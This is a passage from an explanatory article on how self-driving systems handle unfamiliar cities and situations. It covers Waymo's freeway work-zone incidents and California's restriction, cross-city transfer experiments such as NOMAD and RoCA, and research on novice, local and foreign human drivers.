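Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymo calls such moments "edge cases" and points to its low rate of serious crashes. After the November incidents, a Waymo spokesperson called the freeway episodes "largely isolated incidents", according to Potter. In Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes*, the company describes the two recalls as "standard steps" as it expands into more complex driving.

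Both sides can be right about how rare these events are, because a large fleet regularly meets scenes that few passengers ever see. Waymo provides over half a million trips a week, so the 11 autumn incidents were isolated among the roughly three million trips in those 40 days. As with the school buses, though, it is more useful to compare the incidents with the number of closures the cars passed correctly than with all trips.

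The disagreement is mainly about what counts as one type of situation. A regulator sees lane closures as a single problem, which Waymo had known about since April. An engineer may see a new arrangement of cones, lights and merging traffic that the software had never encountered. That description can be accurate but still a poor defence, because every closure is new in some detail, and a driver who has learned what cones mean doesn't need to have seen that particular arrangement.

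### What California wants to see

The DMV found that Waymo's driverless freeway driving posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because its cars kept entering work zones, where workers and equipment are present. Until recently, the department could only suspend or revoke a company's whole permit. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains that new rules let the department restrict a fleet by area, road type, weather or hours. The November order therefore removed freeways from Waymo's operational design domain and left its city service running.

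Waymo then paused freeway trips in Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had used freeways in only five of its 13 operating areas: these three cities, the Bay Area and Los Angeles. Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. Planetizen reported on 30 November that the cars were still off the freeways. Waymo had not finished its remedy for closed lanes when it announced the recall.

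To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to work zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Replaying the known incidents in simulation would be weak evidence, as it was after the Tempe crash. A stronger test would put a specialist at the wheel and use closures and traffic breaks that the engineers had not seen when they wrote the fix.

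## Experiments in moving a driving system to a new city

In a new city, nearly everything can differ a little from the driving logs a system was trained on, including lane widths, junctions, buildings and other drivers' habits, whereas a closed freeway lane in a familiar city changes only one stretch of road. Researchers can measure the effect of these differences by training a system on one city's logs and testing it in another.

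*Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (2020), an early experiment that tested only perception, found that detectors lost accuracy when they moved between the two countries, and that much of the loss came from differing car sizes. A detector that has learned the usual size of German cars tends to draw its boxes too small around American ones. Engineers could correct much of the error if they knew the average size of local cars. Newer experiments also test planning, where the causes of errors are harder to separate.

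### Telling a new city from a harder one

Suppose a system trained in Boston makes more errors in Singapore than at home. Singapore may be unfamiliar to it, or Singapore may be harder for any system. To tell which, researchers also need a system trained in Singapore. If E(A→B) is the error rate of a system trained in city A and tested in city B, then

E(A→B) − E(A→A) = [E(A→B) − E(B→B)] + [E(B→B) − E(A→A)]

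The first bracket is the loss from training in the wrong city. The second is the difference in difficulty between the two cities for systems trained locally.

In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) report results for every combination of training city and test city, using Boston and Singapore. They trained one planner in each city by behaviour cloning on 3,200 recorded nine-second scenes (eight hours of driving), then tested both in a simulator on 800 other scenes from each city. The planners received the positions of nearby vehicles and road lines instead of camera images, so the experiment tested learned planning, not perception. The table shows how often a car reached its goal in time.

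| Planner trained in | Tested in Boston | Tested in Singapore |
|---|---|---|
| Boston | 55.8% | 42.3% |
| Singapore | 36.7% | 55.5% |

The two planners did equally well in the cities where they were trained, so neither city seems harder for a local planner. Almost all of the drop in performance after moving, 13 percentage points for the Boston planner and 19 for the Singapore one, therefore comes from training in the wrong city. However, both planners performed poorly even in their home cities, failing about 44% of the time, and a better planner might lose less by moving.

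### How much the traffic side matters

Wang and colleagues tested whether the planners did worse in each other's city because Boston drives on the right and Singapore on the left. When they mirrored the map of Singapore so that its traffic ran on the right, the Boston planner's success rate rose only from 42.3% to 44.0%. Mirroring Boston for the Singapore planner raised its rate from 36.7% to 38.2%. With 800 test scenes, gains this small could be partly luck.

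The Boston planner failed in 57.7% of its attempts in Singapore. It left the road in 36.0% of attempts and ran out of time without an accident in 20.5%. Only 3.9% involved a collision, so most failures had little to do with oncoming traffic. The researchers point to Singapore's narrower lanes as one cause. When they moved the planner to Pittsburgh, where people drive on the right as they do in Boston, it still had a lot to gain from further training on the new city's map.

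The mirror test may understate the effect of changing sides, because a car that runs off a narrow road fails whichever side it learned to drive on. A head-on collision and a late arrival also count equally as failures in the success rate. In one Singapore scene, two cars using the Boston planner both drifted to their right and hit each other after 3.3 seconds. Such errors may be the most dangerous failures even if they are a small share of the total.

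### SparseDrive in Singapore

In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested a similar move with SparseDrive, an end-to-end research model that plans from camera images. They trained it only on the Boston part of nuScenes, a public dataset from Boston and Singapore, and compared its plans for the next three seconds with the recorded paths. The last two columns show the results after the model adapted itself during the test.

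| Test area | Path error (m) | Collision rate | Path error after adaptation (m) | Collision rate after adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 | 0.01% | – | – |
| Holland Village, Singapore | 1.32 | 0.51% | 1.25 | 0.47% |
| One-North, Singapore | 1.06 | 0.45% | 0.90 | 0.25% |
| Queenstown, Singapore | 1.08 | 0.10% | 0.98 | 0.06% |

The path error roughly doubled. There was no Singapore-trained model for comparison, so some of this increase could come from Singapore being harder to drive in, but another experiment suggests that most of it doesn't. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) also tested SparseDrive on nuScenes, and gave it extra training in each city before testing it there. Its path error was then 0.54 metres in Singapore and 0.67 in Boston, so Singapore was no harder for a model that had trained there. The two teams trained and scored their models differently,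 though, so their figures can't be compared directly.

The collision rates are much less reliable than the path errors. The nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 moments from both cities together, and 0.01% of 6,000 is less than one. If Fang and colleagues used the standard set, the Boston rate could depend on a single bad plan, and the Queenstown rate on very few. The higher rates in the other two districts are harder to dismiss as chance, but the fiftyfold increase from 0.01% to 0.51% is not a reliable measure of how much the risk rose.

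Traffic drives on the left in all three districts, but Holland Village had five times Queenstown's collision rate and a noticeably larger path error. Even if some of this difference is chance, some parts of Singapore are harder than others for a system from Boston.

### Adapting during use

The method in the last two columns lets a network adjust itself as it drives, without anyone labelling the new scenes. In SparseDrive, it changes only 7,680 of 86 million parameters, which takes about 18 milliseconds per frame. The adjustments are meant to reduce the sum of two quantities, one for perception and one for planning.

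The perception term measures how undecided the network is. If q is its confidence that an object is present, the term is the average of

−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

over all its detections. This is largest when q is 0.5 and falls to zero as q approaches 0 or 1, so the adjustments make the network more decisive. That can make it decisively wrong, which is why the method adds a planning term. This is the squared distance between where an earlier plan put the car at this moment and where the car actually is. The program keeps an adjustment only if it reduces this distance, and it resets the network at the start of each new scene.

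Adaptation removed between 10% and 36% of the extra path error in Singapore, and between 8% and 45% of the extra collisions. It also reduced path error on ordinary images slightly, by an average of 1.9% across five models. The improvements in Singapore were larger, at 5% to 15%, so adaptation probably helped with the new city specifically.

However, the planning term has an advantage in this experiment that it would not have in a driverless car. A human drove the car in the recordings, so the car's actual position shows how a person just drove on that road. A driverless car would follow its own plan, so its position would mostly match that plan even if the plan was bad, and the network would learn much less from comparing the two. The experiment is therefore closer to learning from a few seconds of local human driving than to a driverless car adapting on its own.

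Fang and colleagues ran a small closed-loop test in a simulator, and adaptation raised the driving scores of all five models. But the test had only ten routes and used noisy images, not a new city. When they tried several settings for a model, they reported the one with the best score.

### How much local driving helps

RoCA, the method that gives Yasarla's study its name, builds a library of typical scenes and uses it to train the planner. The planning network summarises each scene as a list of numbers, e. The library holds many such summaries, B, each paired with a path W taken from human driving. For a new scene, RoCA predicts

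path = w̄ + κ(e, B) κ(B, B)⁻¹ (W − w̄)

Here w̄ is the average path in the most similar group, and κ measures how similar two summaries are. The prediction starts from the average and moves towards the paths of the scenes that most resemble the new one. The same calculation (a Gaussian process) also gives an uncertainty, which is high when nothing in the library resembles the new scene. The planner is then trained to match these predictions.

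Yasarla and colleagues moved SparseDrive between the two cities with different amounts of local information.

| Local information and training | Boston to Singapore: path error (m) | Collision rate | Singapore to Boston: path error (m) | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, ordinary training | 0.904 | 0.174% | 1.014 | 0.241% |
| None, RoCA | 0.791 | 0.154% | 0.886 | 0.156% |
| Images only, RoCA | 0.711 | 0.132% | 0.688 | 0.115% |
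| Images and human paths, ordinary training | 0.544 | 0.114% | 0.671 | 0.122% |
| Images and human paths, RoCA | 0.492 | 0.096% | 0.511 | 0.104% |

Better training in the original city reduced the error in the new city by about 13%. Training on images from the new city without the human driver's paths helped further, and training on recorded driving there helped most. Part of this last gain may come from having more training data, because the models trained on local data had also learned from the original city.

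The model may also need less local data if engineers choose it well. Using RoCA, SparseDrive had an error of 0.561 metres in Singapore after training on the 15% of local samples with the highest uncertainty. The error was 0.633 metres with a random 15% and 0.544 metres with ordinary training on all the samples. At two samples a second, 15% of the Singapore training data is about 16 minutes of driving, but someone must record the full set before a program can choose from it.

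How much accuracy a planner loses in a new city also depends on the model. With ordinary training on Singapore data, the path error there of VAD, another end-to-end planner, fell only from 1.245 to 1.193 metres, while SparseDrive's fell from 0.904 to 0.544. VAD's collision rate fell more clearly, from 0.430% to 0.263%. A planner with a large error in a new city may therefore be inaccurate everywhere.

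### Why open-loop scores mislead

The SparseDrive and RoCA results above are open-loop scores, and a planner can score well on such a test without sensing the road. AD-MLP is a rough example, since it plans from the car's own motion and doesn't use the cameras. Yasarla and colleagues list its results beside those of camera-based planners for the full nuScenes validation set and for 689 moments when the car must turn.

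| Planner | Path error, full set (m) | Collision rate, full set | Path error, turns (m) | Collision rate, turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AD-MLP | 0.66 | 0.28% | 1.13 | 1.40% |
| UniAD | 0.95 | 0.45% | 1.59 | 0.47% |
| SparseDrive | 0.65 | 0.14% | 0.85 | 0.31% |

On the full set, AD-MLP has a lower path error and collision rate than UniAD, and its path error nearly equals SparseDrive's, because a car's recent motion often predicts its next few seconds well. At turns, AD-MLP's collision rate is five times its rate on the full set and three times UniAD's, yet its path error is still lower than UniAD's. Even a harder test can therefore rank planners wrongly if it measures only the distance from the recorded path.

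This matters for tests in new cities because cars also tend to continue straight ahead in Singapore. A planner that relied mainly on the car's own motion might score almost as well there in an open-loop test, which could be mistaken for good generalisation. SparseDrive also receives the car's own motion as an input, so some of its success may come from the same shortcut.

Very different mistakes can also produce the same path error. A plan that is one metre too far along the road makes the car slightly early, while one that is a metre to the side can put it over the lane line. In the Singapore scenes where vehicles interacted most closely, Fang's Boston-trained SparseDrive had a path error of 0.84 metres, lower than in any of the three districts as a whole, but its collision rate there was 1.15%, more than twice that of the worst district.

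Open-loop tests also hide compounding errors. In Wang's closed-loop test, the Boston planner ran off the road in more than a third of its attempts in Singapore. The planners and datasets differ, but an average path error of about a metre would not reveal that a car had left the road.

### Changing the layout or the appearance

A real move changes the road layout and the look of the streets together. Some experiments change mainly one of them.

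In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) tested the effect of town layout in CARLA, a driving simulator with several invented towns. They kept the weather constant and removed all other traffic. They trained an agent by reinforcement learning in two towns, then had it drive in two others with no further training. To help it generalise, they trained it to predict what future camera views would contain, and discouraged it from using features that revealed which of the two training towns it was in.

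The agent completed 85.6% of its drives in one new town but only 36.6% in the other. This was the best result among the methods compared, all of which had trained in the same two other towns. No agent was trained in the test towns for comparison, so it is unclear whether the second was less familiar or just harder. The agent also learned from its own simulated driving instead of from logs. Still, the gap shows that a result can depend heavily on the choice of test city, even on empty roads.

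*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) changes the appearance of scenes instead. Its benchmark trains models on the Singapore part of nuScenes and tests them in Boston, with a model trained on both cities as an approximate upper limit on performance. CityGen takes the lane lines and object positions from a Singapore scene and generates camera images of it in the style of Boston. The Singapore labels remain valid because everything in the scene stays in the same place. The generator needs written descriptions of Boston, which another model produces from unlabelled video of the city, so this isn't strictly zero-shot transfer.

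| Training data | Object detection score in Boston (out of 100) | Road-scene segmentation score in Boston (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore recordings only | 10.2 | 43.5 |
| With generated images, Singapore descriptions | 11.2 | 46.1 |
| With generated images, Boston descriptions | 13.1 | 50.8 |

Extra images in the style of Singapore gave about a third of the total improvement. The rest came from making the images look like Boston, so the perception system had learned some features specific to Singapore's streets. The planner's path error also fell, from 1.17 to 0.98 metres, when the descriptions changed from Singapore to Boston.

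A detection score of 13 is still very poor. The generated images keep Singapore's roads and left-hand traffic, so models trained on them have never seen Boston's layout. An experiment that changed the layout and the appearance, separately and together, would show how much each contributes.

### Practising on a map

The comparison of four city pairs came from a study that mainly aimed to adapt a driving system to a new city without collecting driving data there. Its method, NOMAD, needs a lane-level map of the new city, including traffic direction, and rough figures for speed limits and traffic density.

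A program places simulated cars on the map and gives each a starting point and a goal. Wang and colleagues generated eight such scenarios for each of 3,200 map sections, or 25,600 in total. Copies of the same planner then control all the cars, and the planner learns by driving among its copies. A car earns 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 for a collision and 0.75 for leaving the road.

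With such simple rewards, cars could learn to reach their goals in ways no human would drive. NOMAD therefore starts from the Boston planner, π⁰, and penalises the new planner, π_θ, for moving too far away from it. The program maximises

J(θ) − λ D(π⁰ ‖ π_θ)

Here J is the usual reinforcement learning objective, based on the rewards, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence is large when the new planner gives little probability to actions that were likely under the old one. The researchers set λ to 0.08. A larger λ keeps the driving more human-like but lets the planner adapt less.

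The system practised for a billion steps, which took 72 hours of computing on one type of data-centre chip. The table shows the results in Singapore. The realism score compares the system's driving with human driving on features such as speed and distance to other cars.

| Planner | Success rate | Realism |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation in Boston | 42.3% | 0.680 |
| Imitation in Singapore | 55.5% | 0.701 |
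| NOMAD, from Boston | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded human drives, replayed | 88.3% | 0.806 |

NOMAD does not drive better than people, even though its best success rate is higher. Converting the human drives into the simulator's coarse steps made the replayed cars miss some goals that the people had presumably reached. NOMAD's lower realism score is a better sign of the remaining gap between it and human drivers.

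Most of the improvement came from keeping the car on the road. The share of attempts in which the car left the road fell from 36.0% to 0.9%, and the share with a collision fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. The method also worked for a move from Singapore to Boston, where the failure rate fell from 63.3% to 13.6%.

Some of this gain may come from extra training rather than the map, because a billion steps of practice is far more training than eight hours of recordings. To check, the researchers let the Boston planner practise on Boston's roads. It improved in Singapore, but much less than with NOMAD. A planner that had both local human driving and local practice did only slightly better than NOMAD. So on this test, practice on the right map replaced most of what local recordings would have added.

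A planner without the Boston starting point eventually reached its goals about 99% of the time, but its realism stayed between about 0.65 and 0.70. This suggests that the Boston-trained planner had learned from the Boston logs how people steer and change speed, and that this remained useful in Singapore. That planner lacked experience of Singapore's roads.

The simulation leaves out perception and uses a simplified model of how cars move. NOMAD also depends on the map. Its cars became too cautious beside parked vehicles because the maps didn't mark kerbside parking. They also got lost when they started in an unmapped car park. Local customs are harder still to handle, since a map doesn't show who usually gives way. When the surrounding cars followed recorded human paths instead of reacting, NOMAD succeeded less often, though far more often than the original planner. The researchers say the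 results don't show that such a planner is ready for real roads. Waymo funded the lead researcher, but the experiment did not test Waymo's system.

### What company expansion adds

Companies move much stronger systems than these between cities, but they publish less about how they do it. According to Wang and colleagues, companies usually record human driving in the new city and train the system further on it. They cite Waymo's preparations for Tokyo. Reuters reported in April 2025 that Waymo would begin collecting data there with human drivers. Japan drives on the left, so the plan may mean that Waymo didn't expect its American logs to be enough. But a company would also want local driving data to build maps and test its system, even if the planner needed no retraining.

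The British company Wayve reports a more ambitious result. Its 2025 account of driving in 500 cities supports the idea that a large model can drive in a new city without local training data if the city is similar enough to those it trained on. Wang and colleagues add that the model still needs local demonstrations in cities where traffic is clearly different. This fits the academic results, where local data helped considerably, but the evidence comes from the company. To compare it with those results, outsiders would need to know how much local driving was done in each city, whether and how maps were used, and how often a safety driver took over before and after any retraining.

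Waymo's expansion within the United States is stronger evidence in one respect, because its cars carry passengers there with nobody at the wheel. Its failures at school buses, floods and freeway closures each occurred in at least two areas, so the software apparently had the same weaknesses in different cities. However, a successful launch doesn't show that the planner transferred without help, since Waymo can map a city, test there with staff on board and retrain before it opens the service.

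Claims about Tesla's system in China or Europe are harder to interpret because it is a driver-assistance system. If the driver corrects the steering before anything happens, there may be no public sign that the system handled a local road badly. A video of a trip without interventions is also weak evidence, because it doesn't show how many other trips needed them.

### Small datasets and chosen cities

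The academic experiments probably exaggerate how much performance drops in a new city. At two samples a second, the Boston training data for SparseDrive is a little over two hours of driving. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours, about 200,000 times as much. A network trained on two hours of driving in Boston may not drive well anywhere, and it has only a few streets from which to learn which features matter.

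Training in a single city makes this worse. If every road in the logs has wide lanes, a planner can assume wide lanes without making errors during training. With logs from ten varied cities, that assumption would cause errors, and training would penalise it. A company with such logs could therefore see a much smaller performance drop in an eleventh city, even if its network had the same design as the academic one. The gains from RoCA are consistent with this, since better training reduced the drop before the model was given any data from the new city.

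Company results probably err in the other direction, because a company chooses where and when to launch. Suppose its system would fail once per 100,000 miles in the easiest of 20 cities, twice in the next easiest, and so on up to 20 times in the hardest. The average across all 20 is 10.5. If the company launches only in the ten easiest, the same software has a published average of 5.5. The company can lower the figure further by leaving out difficult roads or waiting to launch until retraining has fixed the worst problems.

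The true loss for a well-trained system therefore probably lies between the two, but the gap is wide. A company could narrow it by freezing its software before entering a city, choosing the test routes in advance and publishing the results of its first supervised miles. It would need to do this for every city it tried, including those where it decided not to launch.

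## How people drive in places and situations new to them

A planner that keeps leaving the road when moved from Boston to Singapore seems to adapt worse than a person who gets off a plane, rents a car and drives to a hotel. This comparison assumes that people drive almost as well in a new place as at home, and that they learned to drive from very little experience. Crash records and driving experiments can test both assumptions.

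### Twenty hours of practice

The best-known version of the comparison comes from Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then Meta's chief AI scientist. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) presents his argument that a teenager who has never driven can learn with only about 20 hours of practice, whereas the best autonomous systems need millions or billions of labelled examples and millions of simulated trials, and still drive less reliably.

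LeCun concludes that people have what he calls a world model, which these systems lack. It predicts what will probably happen next and what an action would cause. A teenager who has never driven on snow still knows that it is slippery and that aggressive driving could cause a skid. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, he gives the example of a road beside a cliff. A learner driver already knows that turning towards the edge would send the car over it, whereas a system that learns only by trial and error would have to drive off the cliff thousands of times to learn this.

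By 17, a learner driver has spent years watching objects move, walking and cycling, riding as a passenger and working out what other people want. On the podcast, LeCun agrees with people who point to this background knowledge, and says the real question is how humans acquire it. He says babies do so mostly by watching. His argument is therefore about the kind of learning as much as the amount of data.

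His own figures show how much the 20 hours leave out. LeCun (2026), in *World Models*, a set of lecture slides, estimates that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years, and that the optic nerves carry about two million bytes a second. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2,000,000 ≈ 1.15 × 10¹⁴ bytes

which is slightly more than the text used to train a typical large language model. At the same 4,000 hours a year, a 17-year-old has been awake for 68,000 hours. Waymo's scaling study used 447,000 hours of driving, about 22,000 times the learner's 20 hours of practice but less than seven times the learner's waking life.

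Neither ratio is a fair measure, because most of childhood has nothing to do with driving and most of a driving log is uneventful. But childhood includes much that the logs lack. A learner may never have driven past a police officer with a raised hand, but has seen thousands of people signal "stop" with their hands.

Watching the world may not explain all of the human advantage either. LeCun's slides describe V-JEPA 2, a model that learns much as he recommends, by predicting hidden parts of videos. It trained on a million hours of video, about 60 times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, but LeCun credits such models with only some level of common sense. Children also handle objects and choose where to look, and evolution may have given them a head start.

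### Skill that data can buy

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made an argument related to LeCun's. He separates skill at a task from the ability to generalise, meaning to handle situations unlike those already encountered. He argues that developers can increase a system's skill by writing in knowledge or adding training data without improving its ability to generalise at all.

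His example is a lookup table that finds the stored situation most similar to the present one and repeats the action that worked there. With enough stored situations, it could play any video game well. But storing more situations would not improve its ability to cope with new ones, which depends only on how it measures similarity.

Chollet calls this local generalisation. He uses "broad generalisation" for handling a whole field of activity, including situations that its designers could not have foreseen, and gives a car that can drive anywhere as an example. In simplified form, his measure of intelligence averages the following over many tasks:

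difficulty of generalising ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

On Chollet's measure of intelligence, a system scores well if it masters something very different from what it has met before, with little built-in knowledge and little practice. The 20-hour comparison between human learners and self-driving cars leaves out most of the relevant knowledge and experience, including the learner's childhood and inherited abilities and the maps and written rules that engineers give a car. Chollet says that humans combine ample amounts of both prior knowledge and experience.

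He also asks whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. If an engineer thinks of an elephant on the road and simulates a thousand of them, the engineer deserves much of the credit when the car handles a real one. By this standard, even the autumn freeway closures were only partly new to Waymo, because its engineers already knew about closures in general.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a reply written as a dialogue, expresses doubt that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to learning efficiently. That objection matters little here, because a passenger cares whether the car can handle an unfamiliar scene, whatever the ability is called. A passenger also has no reason to mind if a company produced that ability by training on data, provided the data covered the scenes the car will meet.

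Chollet's 2019 description of neural networks as conceptually similar to his lookup table is more open to challenge. Poutine made most of its progress on Waymo's rare scenes before training on any of them, which suggests that his description is too strict for newer models.

### The first months of driving alone

LeCun claims in *Learning From Observation* that many people learn to drive "fairly safely" in 20 hours, but new drivers' crash records don't support the word "safely".

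*Changes in collision rates among novice drivers* (Mayhew, Simpson and Pak, 2003) found that new drivers' crash rates fall most steeply in the first six months. Among 40,661 drivers in Nova Scotia, Canada, the collision rate fell by 33% between the first and sixth months after they got a licence. It fell by 27% among those aged 20 or over, so teenagers growing up can't be the whole explanation. These figures come from *How can we produce safer new drivers?* (Helman, Grayson and Parkes, 2010), a review for TRL, a British transport research organisation.

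Learners still driving under supervision had few collisions, and their collision rate did not change over two years. An experienced adult in the next seat evidently prevents many of their mistakes, so the risk appears when they start driving alone. In a Level 2 car, the driver's supervision can similarly hide the software's errors.

Months are a rough measure of experience because some people drive far more than others. McCartt and colleagues asked 911 American high school students about both their mileage and their collisions.

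| Miles driven since getting a licence | Collisions per 10,000 miles |
|---|---|
| First 250 | 3.2 |
| By 500 | 1.8 |
| By 750 | 1.3 |
| By 1,000 | about 0.7 |

After that, the rate stayed between about 0.5 and 1.0 up to 3,500 miles. If each row describes a block of 250 miles, the students had about one collision for every six drivers in their first 1,000 miles. The last row is uncertain because 911 students driving 250 miles at that rate would have only about 16 collisions. The true rate could easily be 50% higher, but the fall from 3.2 is too large to be due to chance. The students reported their own collisions and may have forgotten or hidden some.

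At an average of 30 mph, 1,000 miles takes about 33 hours. Correcting LeCun's figure from 20 hours to 50 or 60 makes little difference to his point about data, because even someone with 1,000 hours at the wheel has done less than a four-hundredth of the driving in Waymo's study. The correction matters more for the human side of the comparison, because it shows that a person with only 20 hours of practice is a poor standard for safe driving. The crash rate of novices is up to ten times that of the safest age group (University of Waikato, 2014).

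Improvement continues long after the first 1,000 miles. Foss, Martell and colleagues (2011), in *Measuring Changes in Teenage Driver Crash Characteristics*, matched licence records for 629,144 young drivers in North Carolina with 256,975 crashes in their first three years. On a scale that set the worst month at 1, the crash rate in month x followed

y = 1.224x^(−0.273)

The rate therefore fell by 1 − 2^(−0.273), or about 17%, with each doubling of the time since getting a licence. Psychologists find curves of this shape when people practise many kinds of task. Waymo's prediction errors also fell as a power of the computing used in training, but the exponents can't be compared because the two curves measure such different things.

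The North Carolina rates are per driver, not per mile. Teenagers tend to drive more as they get older, so the rate per mile probably fell faster than the curve shows. But some of the improvement may come from growing up, or from changes in when and with whom they drive.

### What new drivers learn

The North Carolina teenagers had already driven under supervision for 12 months, so they presumably knew how to steer and brake. Yet some apparently simple mistakes became much rarer soon after they began driving alone. Foss and colleagues found that crashes fell especially fast when they involved turning left, pulling out of a driveway, running off the road to the right or hitting a parked vehicle. Failures to give way and steering overcorrections also fell quickly. Rear-end crashes fell more slowly than crashes overall.

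A left turn in America crosses oncoming traffic, so the driver must judge whether a gap is long enough. People evidently need practice at this, even after 17 years of watching cars move. Kinnear, Wallbank and Chowdhury write in *Investigation of young novice driver collision types* that it is still unclear what drivers learn in their first months of driving that makes them safer.

Part of what new drivers learn from experience seems to be how to anticipate danger. Helman and colleagues describe an experiment that measured tiny changes in how well people's skin conducted electricity while they watched videos of developing road hazards. After about 1,000 miles of driving, new drivers began to react like people with at least three years' experience. Ordinary driver education has had little or no direct effect on crash rates, but training in spotting hazards has reduced some kinds of crash in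 Britain.

More practice before the test may also help. According to a TRL report, Sweden greatly increased practice by lowering the age for starting to learn from 17½ to 16, and new drivers became substantially safer. Results in Norway were less encouraging. In the Nova Scotia data, supervised learners showed no sign of improving, but their collision rate was already close to zero and may be too blunt a measure to show what they gained.

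General knowledge of the world lets a learner drive acceptably in ordinary traffic within tens of hours, but it doesn't replace experience in traffic. The teenager in LeCun's example knows that snow is slippery but still has to learn how early to brake on it.

### When the road is too familiar

Experiments only partly support the expectation that, for someone who can already drive, a new road is harder than the daily commute. Intini, Colonna and Ryeng (2019), in *Route familiarity in road safety*, reviewed studies from Europe, North America, Asia and Oceania and found that people often drive less carefully on roads they know well.

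On a new road, drivers have to think about what they are doing. As they repeat the route, driving becomes automatic and their minds wander. In one study in the review, researchers repeatedly asked 11 women what they were thinking about as they drove their usual route between home and work, and 63% of the answers had nothing to do with driving. In another, people who had driven a simulated road four times that day took longer to brake and left less space behind the car in front than people new to the road. A study of American drivers on real roads found that people who crossed an intersection more than once a week were distracted more often and sped more often than people who crossed it once a year.

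Familiarity with a road becomes dangerous when something on it changes. Martens and Fox had people drive the same simulated route 23 times over five days, then changed who had priority at an intersection. Most drivers didn't notice. In a later experiment, Martens made a road no-entry after 18 drives, and again most people failed to respond, though the new sign was in view and they presumably knew what it meant.

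These are simulator results, so the drivers risked nothing by ignoring a sign. People also don't usually get to know a road by driving it 18 times in a day. The on-road studies are more realistic but smaller. One, on where drivers look, followed a single professional driver.

Crash statistics can't easily show whether familiar or unfamiliar roads are more dangerous, because people do most of their driving on familiar ones. In *Self-Reported Route Familiarity and Road Safety Negative Outcomes* (Intini, Berloco and colleagues, 2020), drivers surveyed in Italy and Norway said most of their accidents happened on routes they often used. If someone drives 80% of their miles on familiar roads and has 75% of their crashes there, their crash rate per mile is still about 1.3 times as high on unfamiliar roads, or (25/20) ÷ (75/80).

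Studies that take travel into account disagree about whether driving is riskier on familiar roads. In New Zealand, the area within 11 kilometres of home accounted for a larger share of drivers' crashes than of their journeys. But a study of data from insurers' tracking devices found that people who mostly drove familiar routes were less likely to report an accident. The roads near home may have more junctions than the average road, which would raise the share of crashes there. People who use many unfamiliar roads may also drive more, which would give them more chances to have an accident. The safest conclusion is that familiar and unfamiliar roads carry different risks.

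### Visitors and the other side of the road

Foreign drivers are the closest human equivalent to a self-driving system in a new city. Several studies in Intini and colleagues' review used police records to compare foreign drivers with residents.

In Greece, foreign drivers in crashes were more likely than local drivers to be at fault, and they had particular trouble at junctions. An American study also found that foreign drivers were more often at fault, with wrong-way driving and improper manoeuvres among the causes. In Australia, head-on and sideswipe collisions made up a larger share of foreigners' crashes than of residents' crashes, while collisions with fixed objects, pedestrians, parked cars and animals made up a smaller share.

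Head-on collisions can make up a larger share of tourists' crashes than of residents' even if tourists have no more of them per mile. This could happen if tourists rarely hit parked cars because they spend their time on highways. Police records seldom include how far each group drove. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by comparing only drivers who crashed and asking who was to blame, but an officer may be more likely to blame someone who can't explain what happened in the local language. A visitor may also be tired after a long flight, driving a rented car with unfamiliar controls, and on scenic roads that residents rarely use.

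Measuring the effect of switching sides of the road is harder still. Foreign drivers in Australia, which drives on the left, include people from Britain and New Zealand, who also drive on the left at home, so head-on collisions among foreign drivers there may not come from drifting to the right out of habit. A better study would compare visitors from left-driving and right-driving countries who rented similar cars in the same place. If head-on crashes were more common only among those who had switched sides, fatigue and unfamiliar roads would be poor explanations.

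On 3 September 1967, Sweden switched overnight from driving on the left to driving on the right. Crashes fell at first, then returned towards their earlier level as people got used to the change. The usual explanation for the initial fall is that drivers took more care because they were unsure of themselves.

Drivers' caution was not the only reason Sweden's switch to driving on the right went well. The country had also lowered speed limits and publicised the change heavily, and most Swedish cars already had the steering wheel on the left, which suits driving on the right. Drivers in doubt could follow the car in front, because everyone else had switched too. A tourist leaving an empty petrol station at night has no car to follow.

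Even so, the episode shows that people can take in "keep right from Sunday" as one instruction and apply it at every junction without any recorded examples, which the imitation-trained planners of the last section could not do. The old habit remains, though, and can return when attention lapses. People seem to manage the change partly by slowing down until the new side feels normal.

### People at school buses, closed lanes and floods

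Driverless cars have failed at school buses, freeway closures and flooded roads. People fail there too, but for a mixture of reasons that matters to the comparison. To do the right thing, a driver must notice the signal, understand it and choose to obey it. If n is the chance of noticing, u the chance of understanding after noticing, and c the chance of obeying after understanding, the chance of failing is

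1 − n × u × c

Suppose that drivers notice a signal 95% of the time, understand it 98% of the time when they notice it, and do what it requires 90% of the time when they understand it. They then fail about 16% of the time, although only 2% of those who notice the signal misunderstand it. A car that failed 10% of the time because it didn't understand the signal would fail less often than the drivers but misunderstand the signal more often.

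Intini and colleagues' review includes evidence from Japan that separates some of these causes. Foreign drivers there were more likely than residents to commit comprehension violations, such as misreading road signs, while residents committed comparatively more speeding violations. A study of women drivers in Israel likewise found more violations and dangerous behaviour in familiar places than in unfamiliar ones. Being new to a place seems to lower u, while knowing it well lowers n and c.

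Human drivers have a bad record at school buses. Five passed the bus in Austin on 12 January, and the city has had 8,000 violations. Calculating a failure rate from either figure would also require the number of drivers who stopped.

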